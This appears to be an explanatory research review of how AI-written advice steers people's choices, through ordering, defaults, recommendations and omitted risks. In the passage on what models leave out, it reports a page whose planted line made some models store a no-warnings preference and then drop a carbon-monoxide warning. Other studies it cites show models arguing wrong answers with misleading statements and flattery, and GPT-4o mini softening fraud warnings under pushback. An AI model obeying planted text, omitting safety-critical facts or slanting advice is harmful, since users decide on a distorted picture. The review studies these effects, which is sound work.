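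Wang and colleagues' published coefficients give no sign that a summary's early influence lasts once people have read the reviews. They conclude that the summary anchored people's opinions, but their measure records movement at each step, not where people ended up. When the sources disagreed, the coefficients imply that people who read the summary first moved about 0.9 points towards it and then about 1.7 points back, a net move of about 0.8 points towards the reviews. People who read the reviews first moved about 1.1 points towards them and then about 0.5 back, a net move of about 0.6. These figures are a rough reconstruction from averages, and the difference between the two net moves may be noise.

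The information that comes first matters more for people who don't read further. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results.

Readers can also sensibly give a summary less weight when it comes second, because it condenses the same kind of material they have just read and may add little. Individual reviews can still add details after a summary, such as how one owner's camera shutter stuck in the middle of a photo shoot.

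Participants underrated the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had moved them more in about 28%. In roughly 28% of cases people ranked the reviews first although the summary had moved them more, and they made the opposite error in only about 5%. This analysis was also exploratory, and "helpful" doesn't mean quite the same as "influential". Someone who forms an opinion from a summary and then finds that four reviews support it could reasonably call the reviews more helpful, even though only the summary changed her rating. Still, the result resembles the coffee and hotel experiments, where people's answers about the explanations didn't reliably show what had changed their choices.

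### Why first place did less for e-books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked frequent e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive. When an AI chat listed randomly chosen "sponsored" books first, with neutral descriptions, 26.8% of people picked a sponsored book. This was 4.4 points more than with a search engine, and the difference was not significant. The search engine also listed sponsored books first, so the comparison tests the effect of switching from search to chat, not the effect of being listed first.

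A better benchmark is the rate expected if people ignored position, which is about 20% because one book in five was sponsored. People using the chat picked a sponsored book 26.8% of the time, significantly above that benchmark, while the search engine's rate of 22.4% was not significantly above it. First place in the chat seems to have raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 11.

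Part of the apparent gap between the two experiments may come from their units, because half a point on an attitude scale can't be converted into percentage points of choice. A shopper whose rating of a camera rises from 3.5 to 4 may still buy the other camera. Ratings are also easy to change when no money is involved. But ballot order affects voters, who are making real choices, so making a real choice doesn't by itself prevent order effects.

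Existing preferences are a more convincing explanation. Frequent readers know which genres and authors they like, but few people have firm views about which garbage bag to choose for a friend. The ballot studies support this best, because the same lottery for ballot order affected votes for obscure offices but had almost no effect where voters recognised the candidates or their parties.

It probably also matters whether people are choosing from a menu or reading a text. The chat retrieved five books at a time, and people could swipe through them all in seconds. Order there affects which option people notice. In the summary experiment, everyone had to read all the evidence about a single product, and order affected how they took it in.

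Other results on menus are mixed. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), the order of products shifted people's choices by 4 points, which was not significant. But people choosing songs from a list strongly preferred early positions, far more than most language models did when given the same task in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026).

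### The order of whole plans

No randomised experiment seems to have varied the order of whole AI-written plans, or of any other AI-written options with several steps. The closest test is *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), in which people chose films, books or podcasts from 150 options. Some saw them in random order, some in an order that ChatGPT had chosen for everyone, and some in a personalised order. The order had no significant effect on how distinctive or varied their choices were. But people could favour the top of a list without choosing a less varied set, so this result doesn't rule out an effect on which options they chose. The options were also much shorter than many plans, since a film can be described in one line and a flood plan takes many pages.

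If a council will read both of two flood plans, the other evidence suggests that listing plan A first has a small effect on its choice, perhaps a few percentage points. I would expect a larger effect if the AI offered twenty plans, or if the members had no view on flooding and no engineer to ask. Having another model pick from the list would not reliably solve the problem, because models can also favor the first option. Models recommended the first-listed hotel 2 to 4 percentage points more often than later ones in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), and an AI shopper chose the first option in 56.3% of trials in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026).

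The order of facts within the document could matter more than the order of the plans. A busy council member may read the opening summary and leave the engineers' tables for later. If the summary begins with plan B's extra 15 million and plan A's eight-month bridge closure first appears on page 18, she may vote without having read about the closure.

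## Does marking one option as the default or the recommendation make people adopt it?

Usually it does, though the size of the effect varies a great deal between settings. If plan A is the default in a draft resolution, it goes ahead unless the council acts to avoid it, whereas a plan that a report only recommends still needs the council to adopt it. AI-written plans contain more recommendations than defaults, but researchers have studied defaults for longer, and some of the reasons defaults work also apply to recommendations.

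### Why people keep a default

The simplest reason people keep a default is that it saves effort. To replace plan A in the draft resolution, a council member has to write an amendment and win support for it, while keeping plan A takes no work. If she only mildly prefers plan B, she may decide the difference isn't worth the trouble.

People also read a default as an endorsement. Council members may assume that whoever drafted the resolution compared the plans and had a reason for choosing A. As with framing, that assumption is reasonable if an experienced engineer wrote the draft, but not if a language model named plan A because the template had a blank to fill. People follow defaults less when they distrust whoever set them.

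Finally, a default can shift the reference point, as the wording does in the disease problem. Suppose a member values plan A's saving of 15 million at 10 units, values plan B's greater reliability and open bridge at 10 units together, and weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, as in prospect theory. If the draft names plan A, she sees switching to B as a gain of 10 and a loss of 22.5, so she stays with A. By the same reasoning, she stays with B if the draft names plan B.

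### What the default experiments found

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared opt-out, where an option applied unless people declined it, with opt-in, where they had to ask for it. The average effect was *d* = 0.68 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 sets with a yes-or-no outcome, opt-out raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

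That figure compares two opposite defaults, so a council that would otherwise vote without a default should expect a smaller shift. If half the members would choose plan A without a default, and the two defaults had equally strong effects, a 27-point gap would mean that about 63% choose A when the draft names A and 37% when it names B.

The effects also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten were too small to distinguish from chance and two were significantly negative. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation, so the effects differ from study to study. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and seemed to work less well for environmental choices.

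Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how strongly each study's design involved each of the three mechanisms. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like an endorsement or like the existing state of affairs. The effort of opting out made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. It can vary more in public policy. Chile at first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

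If defaults influence people largely because they seem like endorsements, a recommendation could have much of the same effect, even though ignoring it takes no effort. The evidence for this is indirect, because the raters guessed what participants had thought and the studies differed in many other ways.

*The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found, across four experiments and four pilots, that defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had more time. A council that debates a flood plan for a month may therefore be less influenced by a default than one that has to decide at the end of a long meeting.

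### The dispute over nudges

A default is one kind of nudge, a change to how a choice is presented that forbids nothing and leaves financial incentives much the same. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 440 effects from over 200 publications and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43 after a correction to the data. Its estimate for defaults alone was 0.62, close to that of Jachimowicz and colleagues. But small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, a pattern that would result from publication bias, the tendency to report positive results more often than null ones.

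Small studies make this bias worse because they can detect only large effects. A typical published nudge trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points, and its estimate must reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 2 points, such a trial will show a significant success only when chance pushes its estimate to more than double the true effect, so the average of the significant estimates will be far too high.

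*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several ways of adjusting for unpublished results. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. The data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a positive one, so "no evidence" in the title means that the analysis didn't settle whether nudges work on average.

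The results differed by type of nudge. The evidence favoured an average effect of zero by about 34 to 1 for nudges that change the information people see, which include reframing, and by 9 to 1 for reminders and other forms of assistance. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, which include defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12 and the evidence was evenly balanced. The interval ran from 0 to 0.43, which means anything from no effect to about 21 percentage points in a choice where people are evenly split. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average for structural nudges was 0.23 and the evidence favoured a real effect by 3 to 1.

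The estimate of zero effect for information nudges is in tension with the framing results, but it doesn't overturn them. The Many Labs replications of the disease problem counted every result, so selective reporting can't explain the effect they found. Social-norm messages have less support. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) covered 89 studies of health behaviour and found a small positive effect that disappeared after a similar correction. This is another reason to be cautious about the coffee and hotel descriptions that cited other customers.

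Another way to avoid publication bias is to use a complete set of trials. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. The units' 126 trials covered more than 23 million people and mostly tested letters, emails and postcards, such as a reminder to re-enrol in a savings plan. The average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, versus 8.7 points in 26 comparable trials from academic journals.

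DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with no significant result was about a tenth as likely to be published as one with a significant result. Adjusting for this lowers the journal average to 3.2 points, with a wide margin of error. The academic trials also involved face-to-face contact more often, and the government teams worked under tighter constraints, both of which probably contributed to the difference.

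The 1.4-point figure does not measure the effect of defaults. DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their main analysis, and the nudge units had tested them in only one trial because agencies could rarely change a default. The figure also comes from letters asking people to do something they might otherwise have ignored. A council member reading two flood plans is already going to choose one, so influencing that choice should be easier.

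Some critics reject the idea of a single average for all nudges. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) looked up the most extreme food studies in Mertens and colleagues' collection. In one, diners ate more pasta when a cafeteria served them larger portions (*d* = 3.08). In another, putting the vegetarian dishes in their own section of a menu made people less likely to choose them (*d* = −0.24). The mean of those two results, 1.42, would not help anyone predict the effect of a third intervention. They also point out that publication bias can make the average too low, since researchers may not bother to test or publish a default effect that everyone expects.

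Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to the correction because its models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the reported effects are positive, so a curve centred near zero fits only if many negative results went unpublished. A lopsided pattern, with many tiny positive effects and a few large ones, would fit the same data with far fewer results missing. The paper also estimates the average of the positive effects alone at 0.26 to 0.44, depending on the model. This argument is weaker, because the positive part of any distribution has a positive average, and someone designing a new nudge doesn't know in advance whether its effect will be positive.

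Despite this dispute, there is still evidence that defaults have a real and sometimes large effect, but we can't be confident about its average size. Maier and colleagues tested defaults only as part of a broader group. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. It names defaults as an exception, but cites Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so it adds no independent support. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature, but they warn that their checks are unreliable when effects vary as much as these do. The 27-point figure is therefore a fair description of past experiments, but it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be for any particular council.

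### Telling people what to do, or only flagging a risk

An AI adviser can present the same judgment as an instruction or as information. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in a 2021 experiment with GPT-2, a language model that is now very old. The researchers asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

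The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random. They also trained one version of the system to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants read a direct recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag for a risk of violence, or no flag when the system favoured medical help.

Neither clinicians nor lay people treated the groups detectably differently without AI advice, but both did when the biased system gave direct recommendations. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were then 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. When the system gave flags instead of recommendations, the differences were no longer detectable.

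The contrast is clearest in how closely people followed the system. The table shows the odds ratio for calling the police when the system's output favored calling them. An odds ratio of 1 means the system had no influence.

| Participants and system | Direct recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased system | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased system | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Lay people, unbiased system | 2.87 | 1.18 |
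| Lay people, biased system | 3.82 | 0.99 |

If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of such cases, an odds ratio of 2.82 raises that to about 55%. Medical training offered little protection, and experiments that give doctors wrong advice show the same pattern.

Flags protected people from the biased system partly because they had less influence in general. Lay people didn't detectably respond to flags from the unbiased system either, so they also lost any help it could have given. Clinicians who saw the unbiased system's flags did respond to them, perhaps because they were more used to decision-support tools. Clinicians who saw the biased system's flags did not detectably follow them, perhaps because calling the police as often as it suggested seemed unreasonable. Ideally, the council would also use good advice and resist bad advice, but Adam and colleagues can only guess at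 why the clinicians showed this pattern.

### How a recommendation changes the evidence people require

A recommendation may change which mistakes people make without changing how many, so comparing accuracy can miss its effect. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such a change using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes.

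Suppose an engineer has to say whether each of a series of flood plans is sound. Her hit rate, *H*, is the share of sound plans she approves, and her false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of unsound plans she approves. The function *Z* turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *Z*(0.50) is 0, *Z*(0.80) is about 0.84 and *Z*(0.20) is about −0.84. Two measures follow:

*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

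*c* = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

The first, sensitivity, measures how well she separates sound plans from unsound ones. The second, the criterion (*c*), measures how much evidence she wants before she approves a plan. A positive *c* means she is strict and a negative *c* means she is lenient. At zero, she is as likely to reject a sound plan as to approve an unsound one.

With a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, *d′* is 1.68 and *c* is 0. If the rates rise to 0.90 and 0.35, sensitivity (*d′*) barely changes, at 1.67, but *c* falls to about −0.45. Out of 100 sound and 100 unsound plans, she used to make 40 mistakes, 20 of which were approvals of unsound plans. She now makes 45, and 35 of them are approvals of unsound plans. Her accuracy falls only from 80% to 77.5%, but the city would build 15 more unsound flood walls.

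In Benk and Miller's study, 290 people in the United Kingdom did word puzzles in which they judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some chosen to mislead. They did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. One group had no help. The others used one of four versions of a simulated assistant, built from GPT-4 answers that were right 70% of the time.

| What the assistant gave | Change in *c* compared with no assistant |
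|---|---|
| A yes-or-no recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| The evidence and its uncertainties to explore, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three groups that received a recommendation became more willing to say that a theme was present. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity, the ability to tell puzzles with a theme from those without one, differed significantly between any of the groups. People who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion (the amount of evidence they needed to say a theme was present) between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, while people with no recommendation did not. The shift was largest among people who received an explanation, even though it came with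 information about uncertainty that might have made them more careful.

Sensitivity improved with practice in every group, and most among people who explored the evidence without a recommendation. They also took the longest, 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation. Interfaces designed to reduce reliance on AI often require this kind of extra effort.

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but it is not clear that it made anyone's judgment worse. They estimate the starting criterion at 1.16, which is very strict. Even the group with explanations, at about 0.82, said yes too rarely to balance misses and false alarms. With an illustrative sensitivity of 1, such a shift would raise hits from about 25% to 37% and false alarms from about 5% to 9%. If themes are present half the time, people would be right slightly more often. Whether the shift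 is welcome depends on how much harm a false alarm does, which is none in a word puzzle but a good deal in a criminal investigation, the use Benk and Miller have in mind.

People may also simply have copied some of the assistant's answers, rather than lowered their standard of evidence. People this strict say yes less often than an assistant probably would, so copying would lower their criterion even if they judged the words exactly as before. The advantage of leaving the recommendation out is also uncertain, because the criterion in that group differed from the plain recommendation group's by only 0.10, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06.

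Participants who knew more about this kind of task had higher sensitivity but about the same criterion as everyone else. Benk and Miller infer that expertise doesn't make people immune. But the participants were lay people doing puzzles, and a similar overall criterion doesn't show that a recommendation influences the more knowledgeable ones as much as the others.

### How far people follow an AI's allocation

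Most real recommendations can be followed in part, and pension portfolios allow researchers to measure how far people follow them. For *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions already let them choose their own investments. In spring 2024, each participant divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, then saw an AI's recommended allocation and could revise their own. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20), depending on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

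All participants had the same facts about the products, but each was randomly assigned one of two recommendations. GPT-4 Turbo's was aggressive, with 60% in high-risk products, and GPT-4o's was conservative, with 20%. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI but not which model.

About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final portfolios (confidence interval 30% to 43%). The recommendations differed by 40 percentage points in the share given to high-risk products, and the two groups' final portfolios differed by about 14. People who received the aggressive advice ended up with riskier portfolios, with an expected return 1.2 points higher. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably change their expected return per unit of risk.

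Most people followed the advice only partway. In all, 81% changed their portfolio, 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, and on average they went about half of the way. Part of the resistance came from misplaced confidence. After deciding, 27% of participants said their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, which was true of only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else, though some may have formed the belief afterwards to justify ignoring the advice.

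Half of the participants also read a short paragraph explaining the recommended allocation. The share of the difference that carried over was 41% with the explanation and 32% without, a gap that could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction to an increase of about 22 points, so they don't show that explanations are harmless.

The study design probably understates how much a recommendation can influence someone who has no plan of their own. Every participant had already committed to a portfolio, which appeared beside the AI's and gave them an alternative to it. The column for the new allocation started at zero, so keeping the old figures took as much typing as copying the AI's. A pension website that filled in the AI's figures would add the influence of a default to the influence of the advice.

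Although the models recommended exact percentages, their answers varied when the question was repeated. Choi and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer, which GPT-4 Turbo gave 32 times and GPT-4o only 16. Two employees asking the same model the same question could easily have received different allocations, and their pension allocations would probably have reflected part of that difference.

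## What happens when a risk is left out of the advice?

Leaving out a risk can change people's choices a great deal, because readers rarely notice that anything is missing. In economic theory, a writer gains nothing by leaving out a risk if readers are suspicious enough to treat the omission as bad news, but most readers aren't that suspicious. Language models also leave things out for many reasons besides concealment.

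### Why hiding a risk shouldn't work

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. For example, suppose a council member knows that plan A could close the bridge for zero, two, four, six or eight months, and thinks each is equally likely. The writer knows the true figure and wants the council to adopt plan A. The writer can state the figure or leave it out, but can't lie about it.

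If the council member assumes that silence means the average figure, four months, a writer whose true figure is zero or two months does better by stating it. Only writers with figures of four, six or eight months then stay silent, and their average is six. Once she assumes six, the four-month writer also does better by disclosing. The remaining silent writers average seven months, so the six-month writer discloses too. Only the eight-month writer gains nothing by disclosing, so she can conclude that silence means eight months.

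Suppose she thinks plan A is worth 10 million more than plan B, leaving the bridge aside, and counts each month of closure as a cost of 2 million. If the text she reads never mentions the bridge, her choice depends on what she assumes about it.

| What she takes silence to mean | Closure she assumes | Value of A compared with B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no closure | 0 months | +10 million | A |
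| The closure is average | 4 months | +2 million | A |
| The writer is hiding the worst | 8 months | −6 million | B |

The sceptical reader chooses plan B whether or not the text mentions the closure. When the closure is left out, the trusting reader chooses plan A and ends up 6 million worse off than with plan B.

The argument holds only if the reader knows that the writer has the figure. Suppose there is an even chance that the writer never received the engineers' schedule. Silence may then mean only that the writer doesn't know the figure, and a perfectly rational reader's best estimate of the closure is about 4.9 months. At that estimate, the omission still leads her to choose plan A, by a margin of 0.3 million, although the real closure lasts eight months.

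The reader also has to know which facts to expect. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. A buyer who knows about furnaces might ask how often that model breaks down. But a council member who never thinks of the bridge won't notice that the text doesn't mention it.

### Are readers sceptical enough?

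*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a simple laboratory game. One player had private information and chose whether to reveal it, and a second player then had to act. The first players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the second player to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many of the second players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

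A council gets little feedback of that kind. It would find out about the bridge closure when building began, and it might not commission another flood wall for decades.

The players in that game knew there was something to reveal, but the readers in *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) had no such hint. In this preregistered experiment, 1,261 Americans read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended whether it should merge with another school. The full version gave three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Two shorter versions each kept the neutral fact and only one side's arguments.

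Of the people who read the full article, 55% recommended merging. The share was about 88% among those who read only the arguments for merging and about 23% among those who read only the arguments against it.

Readers of the one-sided articles rated the adequacy of their information and their competence to decide as highly as readers of the full article did. They were also more confident, at 71 on a 100-point scale compared with 65. People in every group said they still had questions about the school, but those who had read only half of the arguments had no more questions than those who had read them all.

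Gehlbach and colleagues then showed some of these people the arguments they had missed. The researchers had predicted that people would stick to their first opinion, and about two-thirds did. But enough people switched to bring the overall recommendations back to about the level of the full-article group, and average confidence fell from 71 to 67. A missing fact may therefore do little lasting harm if someone supplies it before the vote. However, the choice was hypothetical, and people may find it harder to change their minds after defending a plan in public.

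### What language models leave out

Researchers have focused much more on made-up information in language models' output, usually called "hallucination", than on missing information. Reiter (2026), in *dont ignore omissions*, searched the papers from ACL 2025, a major conference on language technology, and found 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission".

Yet omissions may be the more common problem in summaries. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians tried a tool that condenses a patient's medical notes and commented on 147 of its summaries. Many comments were positive, but the physicians reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information only 5 times. One summary left out a patient's kidney transplant assessment, although it appeared in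 one of the notes the tool had summarised.

The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle only a few notes at a time, so some gaps may have come from notes it never received. Newer models can handle far more text. The physicians also commented only on what they noticed, and a missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong one, so the true difference could be larger. But an emergency doctor and a family doctor want different details, so some details that one called missing might not have mattered to the other. Kahl and colleagues cite a separate evaluation of 450 clinical notes that found omissions only about twice as often as inventions (3.45% versus 1.47%).

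A second model asked to check for omissions doesn't reliably find them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), an AI judge of clinical notes scored 0.89 when checking content that was there. On omissions, it scored at most 0.556 across the instruction wordings researchers tried, where 0.5 is chance.

Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, measured how often models leave out critical facts, meaning those a person needs for a safe or informed decision. Five inexpensive models answered 100 everyday questions, each with two or three critical facts. When the model's memory contained only background facts about the user, between 4% and 16% of answers left out at least one critical fact, depending on the model. When Cahyono added the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to that memory, the range rose to 12% to 64%. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that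 anything was missing.

In one test, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a petrol generator to keep it out of the rain. In one version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave a 333-word answer that opened with a warning never to run the generator indoors or in the garage, because of carbon monoxide. In another version, the model had earlier summarised a web page containing a line addressed to AI assistants, and had saved a note that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. It answered only, "Under an eave or awning."

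Anyone who can get a model to read such a line can therefore steer its users without making a false claim about any of their choices. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the preference every time they read the page, and 93% and 84% of their later answers, respectively, missed a critical fact, compared with 21% and 7% when the page didn't contain the line. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no effect.

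Most of the added omissions occurred because the answers were shorter. Across the five models, a stored preference or description of the user raised the chance that an answer missed a critical fact by 14 percentage points, but by only 3 when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. A short answer can still include the danger. When the user's preference for short answers was in its memory, the same Gemini model gave a 23-word answer that included the instruction to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house.

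These rates affect how much a reader should infer when a model mentions no risk. Suppose half of all plans carry a serious risk, and a model leaves such a risk out 16% of the time. When the model mentions no risk, the chance that there is one is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.50), or about 14%. If the model leaves it out 64% of the time, the chance is about 39%. (Both rates are Gemini's, and treating each as the chance of missing a single risk simplifies the test.) Disclosure theory recommends that the reader assume the worst, but in both cases that assumption would be wrong more often than not. However, a reader who once asked for short answers and has forgotten about it has no way to know that the chance of an unmentioned risk has changed.

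The people who most need a complete answer may be less likely to get one. According to Cahyono, *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered test of medical answers, found that models give less complete answers when the user appears to be a layperson instead of a physician. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) found that answers about mental health were more likely to leave things out when the user's message was long or showed strong distress.

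### Models that did give the warning

Models that haven't been told to steer people can be better than humans at pointing out an obvious danger. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) ran a preregistered test of seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 12 invented investments. Six were fraudulent, such as one that promised 40% a year with no volatility. No model endorsed any of these six when first asked. In the same role of adviser, 1,201 American adults each assessed one investment, and 13% to 14% of those who saw a fraudulent one endorsed it.

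Powdthavee had expected models to soften their warnings for users who were already keen to invest, because training on human feedback rewards answers that people like. On a scale from 0 to 5, the warnings averaged 4.57 for neutral users and 4.64 for keen ones.

When users pushed back, GPT-4o mini's warnings became 2.33 points weaker on average, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly stronger. Models endorsed a fraudulent investment in only 9 of 3,350 later answers. In a further check, Powdthavee instructed models to maximise user satisfaction. This weakened the warnings by 0.44 points, but every answer still contained a warning.

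The models were also more cautious about good investments, endorsing the legitimate low-risk funds in 44% of cases, compared with 78% for people. General caution may therefore explain part of their record, but it can't explain all of it. On the sensitivity measure *d′*, which accounts for how readily someone endorses an investment, people score about 1.9 on these figures and the models at least 2.7.

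The human advisers were members of the public. Most of them scored well on a financial literacy scale, but licensed advisers might do much better.

This is good evidence that models don't hide glaring dangers by default, even from users who would rather not hear about them. It is weaker evidence about a flood plan, where an eight-month bridge closure is an ordinary drawback that someone has to remember to mention. The models were less consistent on legitimate but risky investments, where Gemini's warnings averaged 1.93 and Claude's 3.60.

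The scores also measured how strongly an answer warned the user, not whether it covered every risk. An answer could warn that an investment was a scam and still leave out half of its problems. These results are therefore consistent with Cahyono's, in which models given no instruction to steer still left critical facts out of some answers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) likewise found that models tended to drop their usual caution about cause and effect when giving practical advice, though it tested only one family of models.

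### True statements that mislead

An adviser arguing for one side can choose true facts that suggest the wrong conclusion. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser, usually a language model, had instructions to argue for a particular answer, which could be right or wrong. Another model then labelled the tactics used in 3,563 conversations. One label covered misleading statements, which were technically true but would encourage someone to choose the wrong answer.

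When people initially disagreed with the model, it was more likely to win them over if it had made misleading statements (odds ratio 1.58, after adjusting for other tactics). An odds ratio of that size would raise a 60% persuasion rate to about 70%.

This association may not mean that the misleading statements changed anyone's mind, because a model might use more of them once a person starts to waver. Jones and colleagues avoided most of that problem when they looked only at the adviser's opening message. In that analysis, misleading statements no longer predicted success, though flattery did.

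The study also can't separate the effect of true but slanted advice from that of false advice, because only 51 conversations (1.4%) contained a misleading statement without a false one. The models had instructions to win an argument, and nothing stopped them from making things up. A model that has to avoid false statements might rely much more on misleading ones, and the study doesn't show how well that would work.

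Two researchers who labelled a sample of the conversations also found it hard to agree on which statements were misleading. Their agreement score was 0.36 for this category and between 0.48 and 0.86 for the others, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes the odds ratio less trustworthy, because it depends on the "misleading" label. The disagreement also suggests that a rule against misleading statements would be difficult to enforce, even with reviewers looking for them.

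The experiments also support Jin and colleagues' finding about feedback. In one experiment, people who learned the right answer after each conversation came to follow a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

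### A missing option is a different problem

When advice leaves out a risk, the plan looks better than it is. If the advice leaves out an option instead, the reader still has an accurate view of the other plans but doesn't learn about one she might have preferred.

Leaving out an option can harm the reader as much as leaving out a risk. If the text describes plan A in full, including the bridge closure, but never mentions plan B, the council member in the earlier example would adopt plan A and again end up 6 million worse off than with plan B.

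The two omissions need different checks, however. A reviewer can find the missing bridge closure by comparing the description of plan A with the engineers' file on it, but that file won't mention plan B. To find a missing option, she has to ask what else the city could do. A model that leans towards existing policies could easily leave out newer alternatives, and reviewers who are used to those policies might not notice.

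Scepticism is also less useful against a missing option. If the advice omits the bridge closure, the council member can assume the longest possible one, because she knows the range. No similar assumption is available for missing alternatives, because there is no fixed list of flood plans and no obvious limit to how good an unlisted one could be.

A problem between these two appears in 20 of the questions in Cahyono's test, where the right choice depended on the user's own priorities and a good answer would have set out the trade-off. With neutral memory, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 0% to 3% of answers. With a stored preference for short answers, this rose to between 3% and 38%. After reading the page with the planted line, DeepSeek left out the trade-off in 95% of its answers. When one user asked whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young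 children, Gemini recommended the train without giving any reason to fly. That user already knew that flying was possible, but someone who asks a more open question, such as how to protect a river district, may not know the alternatives.

### How much would one missing risk matter?

No experiment seems to have tested how deleting one risk from an AI-written plan, and changing nothing else, affects how many people adopt it. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, although the experiment would be simple to run.

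The school article is the nearest evidence on human readers, but people wrote it, not an AI, and each one-sided version left out three arguments. If the three mattered equally and their effects added up, leaving out one would account for about 11 of the 33 points. Real risks probably differ in importance, so leaving one out could have anywhere from no effect to almost the whole effect, depending on how much it matters to the decision.

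Cahyono tested how incomplete answers affect a reader's plans, but used GPT-6 Luna in place of a human reader. The model made a harmful or uninformed plan in 20% to 23% of cases under every condition, even when the answers had many more gaps. Cahyono attributes this to a capable reader filling the gaps from its own knowledge. Whether people would do the same remains open. A council member who drives over the bridge every day might well think to ask about a closure, but she is much less likely to think of a risk that only the engineers know about, such as soft ground under the wall.

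## Do AI models slant their advice when nobody asks them to?

AI models do slant their advice unprompted, in several ways, although most of the research measures what models write rather than what people then choose. There is no neutral text to compare a model's answer with, so researchers use other comparisons. Some compare a summary with the document it summarises. Others change one detail in a question and see how much the answer changes. A few give some people an AI adviser and others none, then compare what the two groups do.

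### Summaries that change the tone of the original

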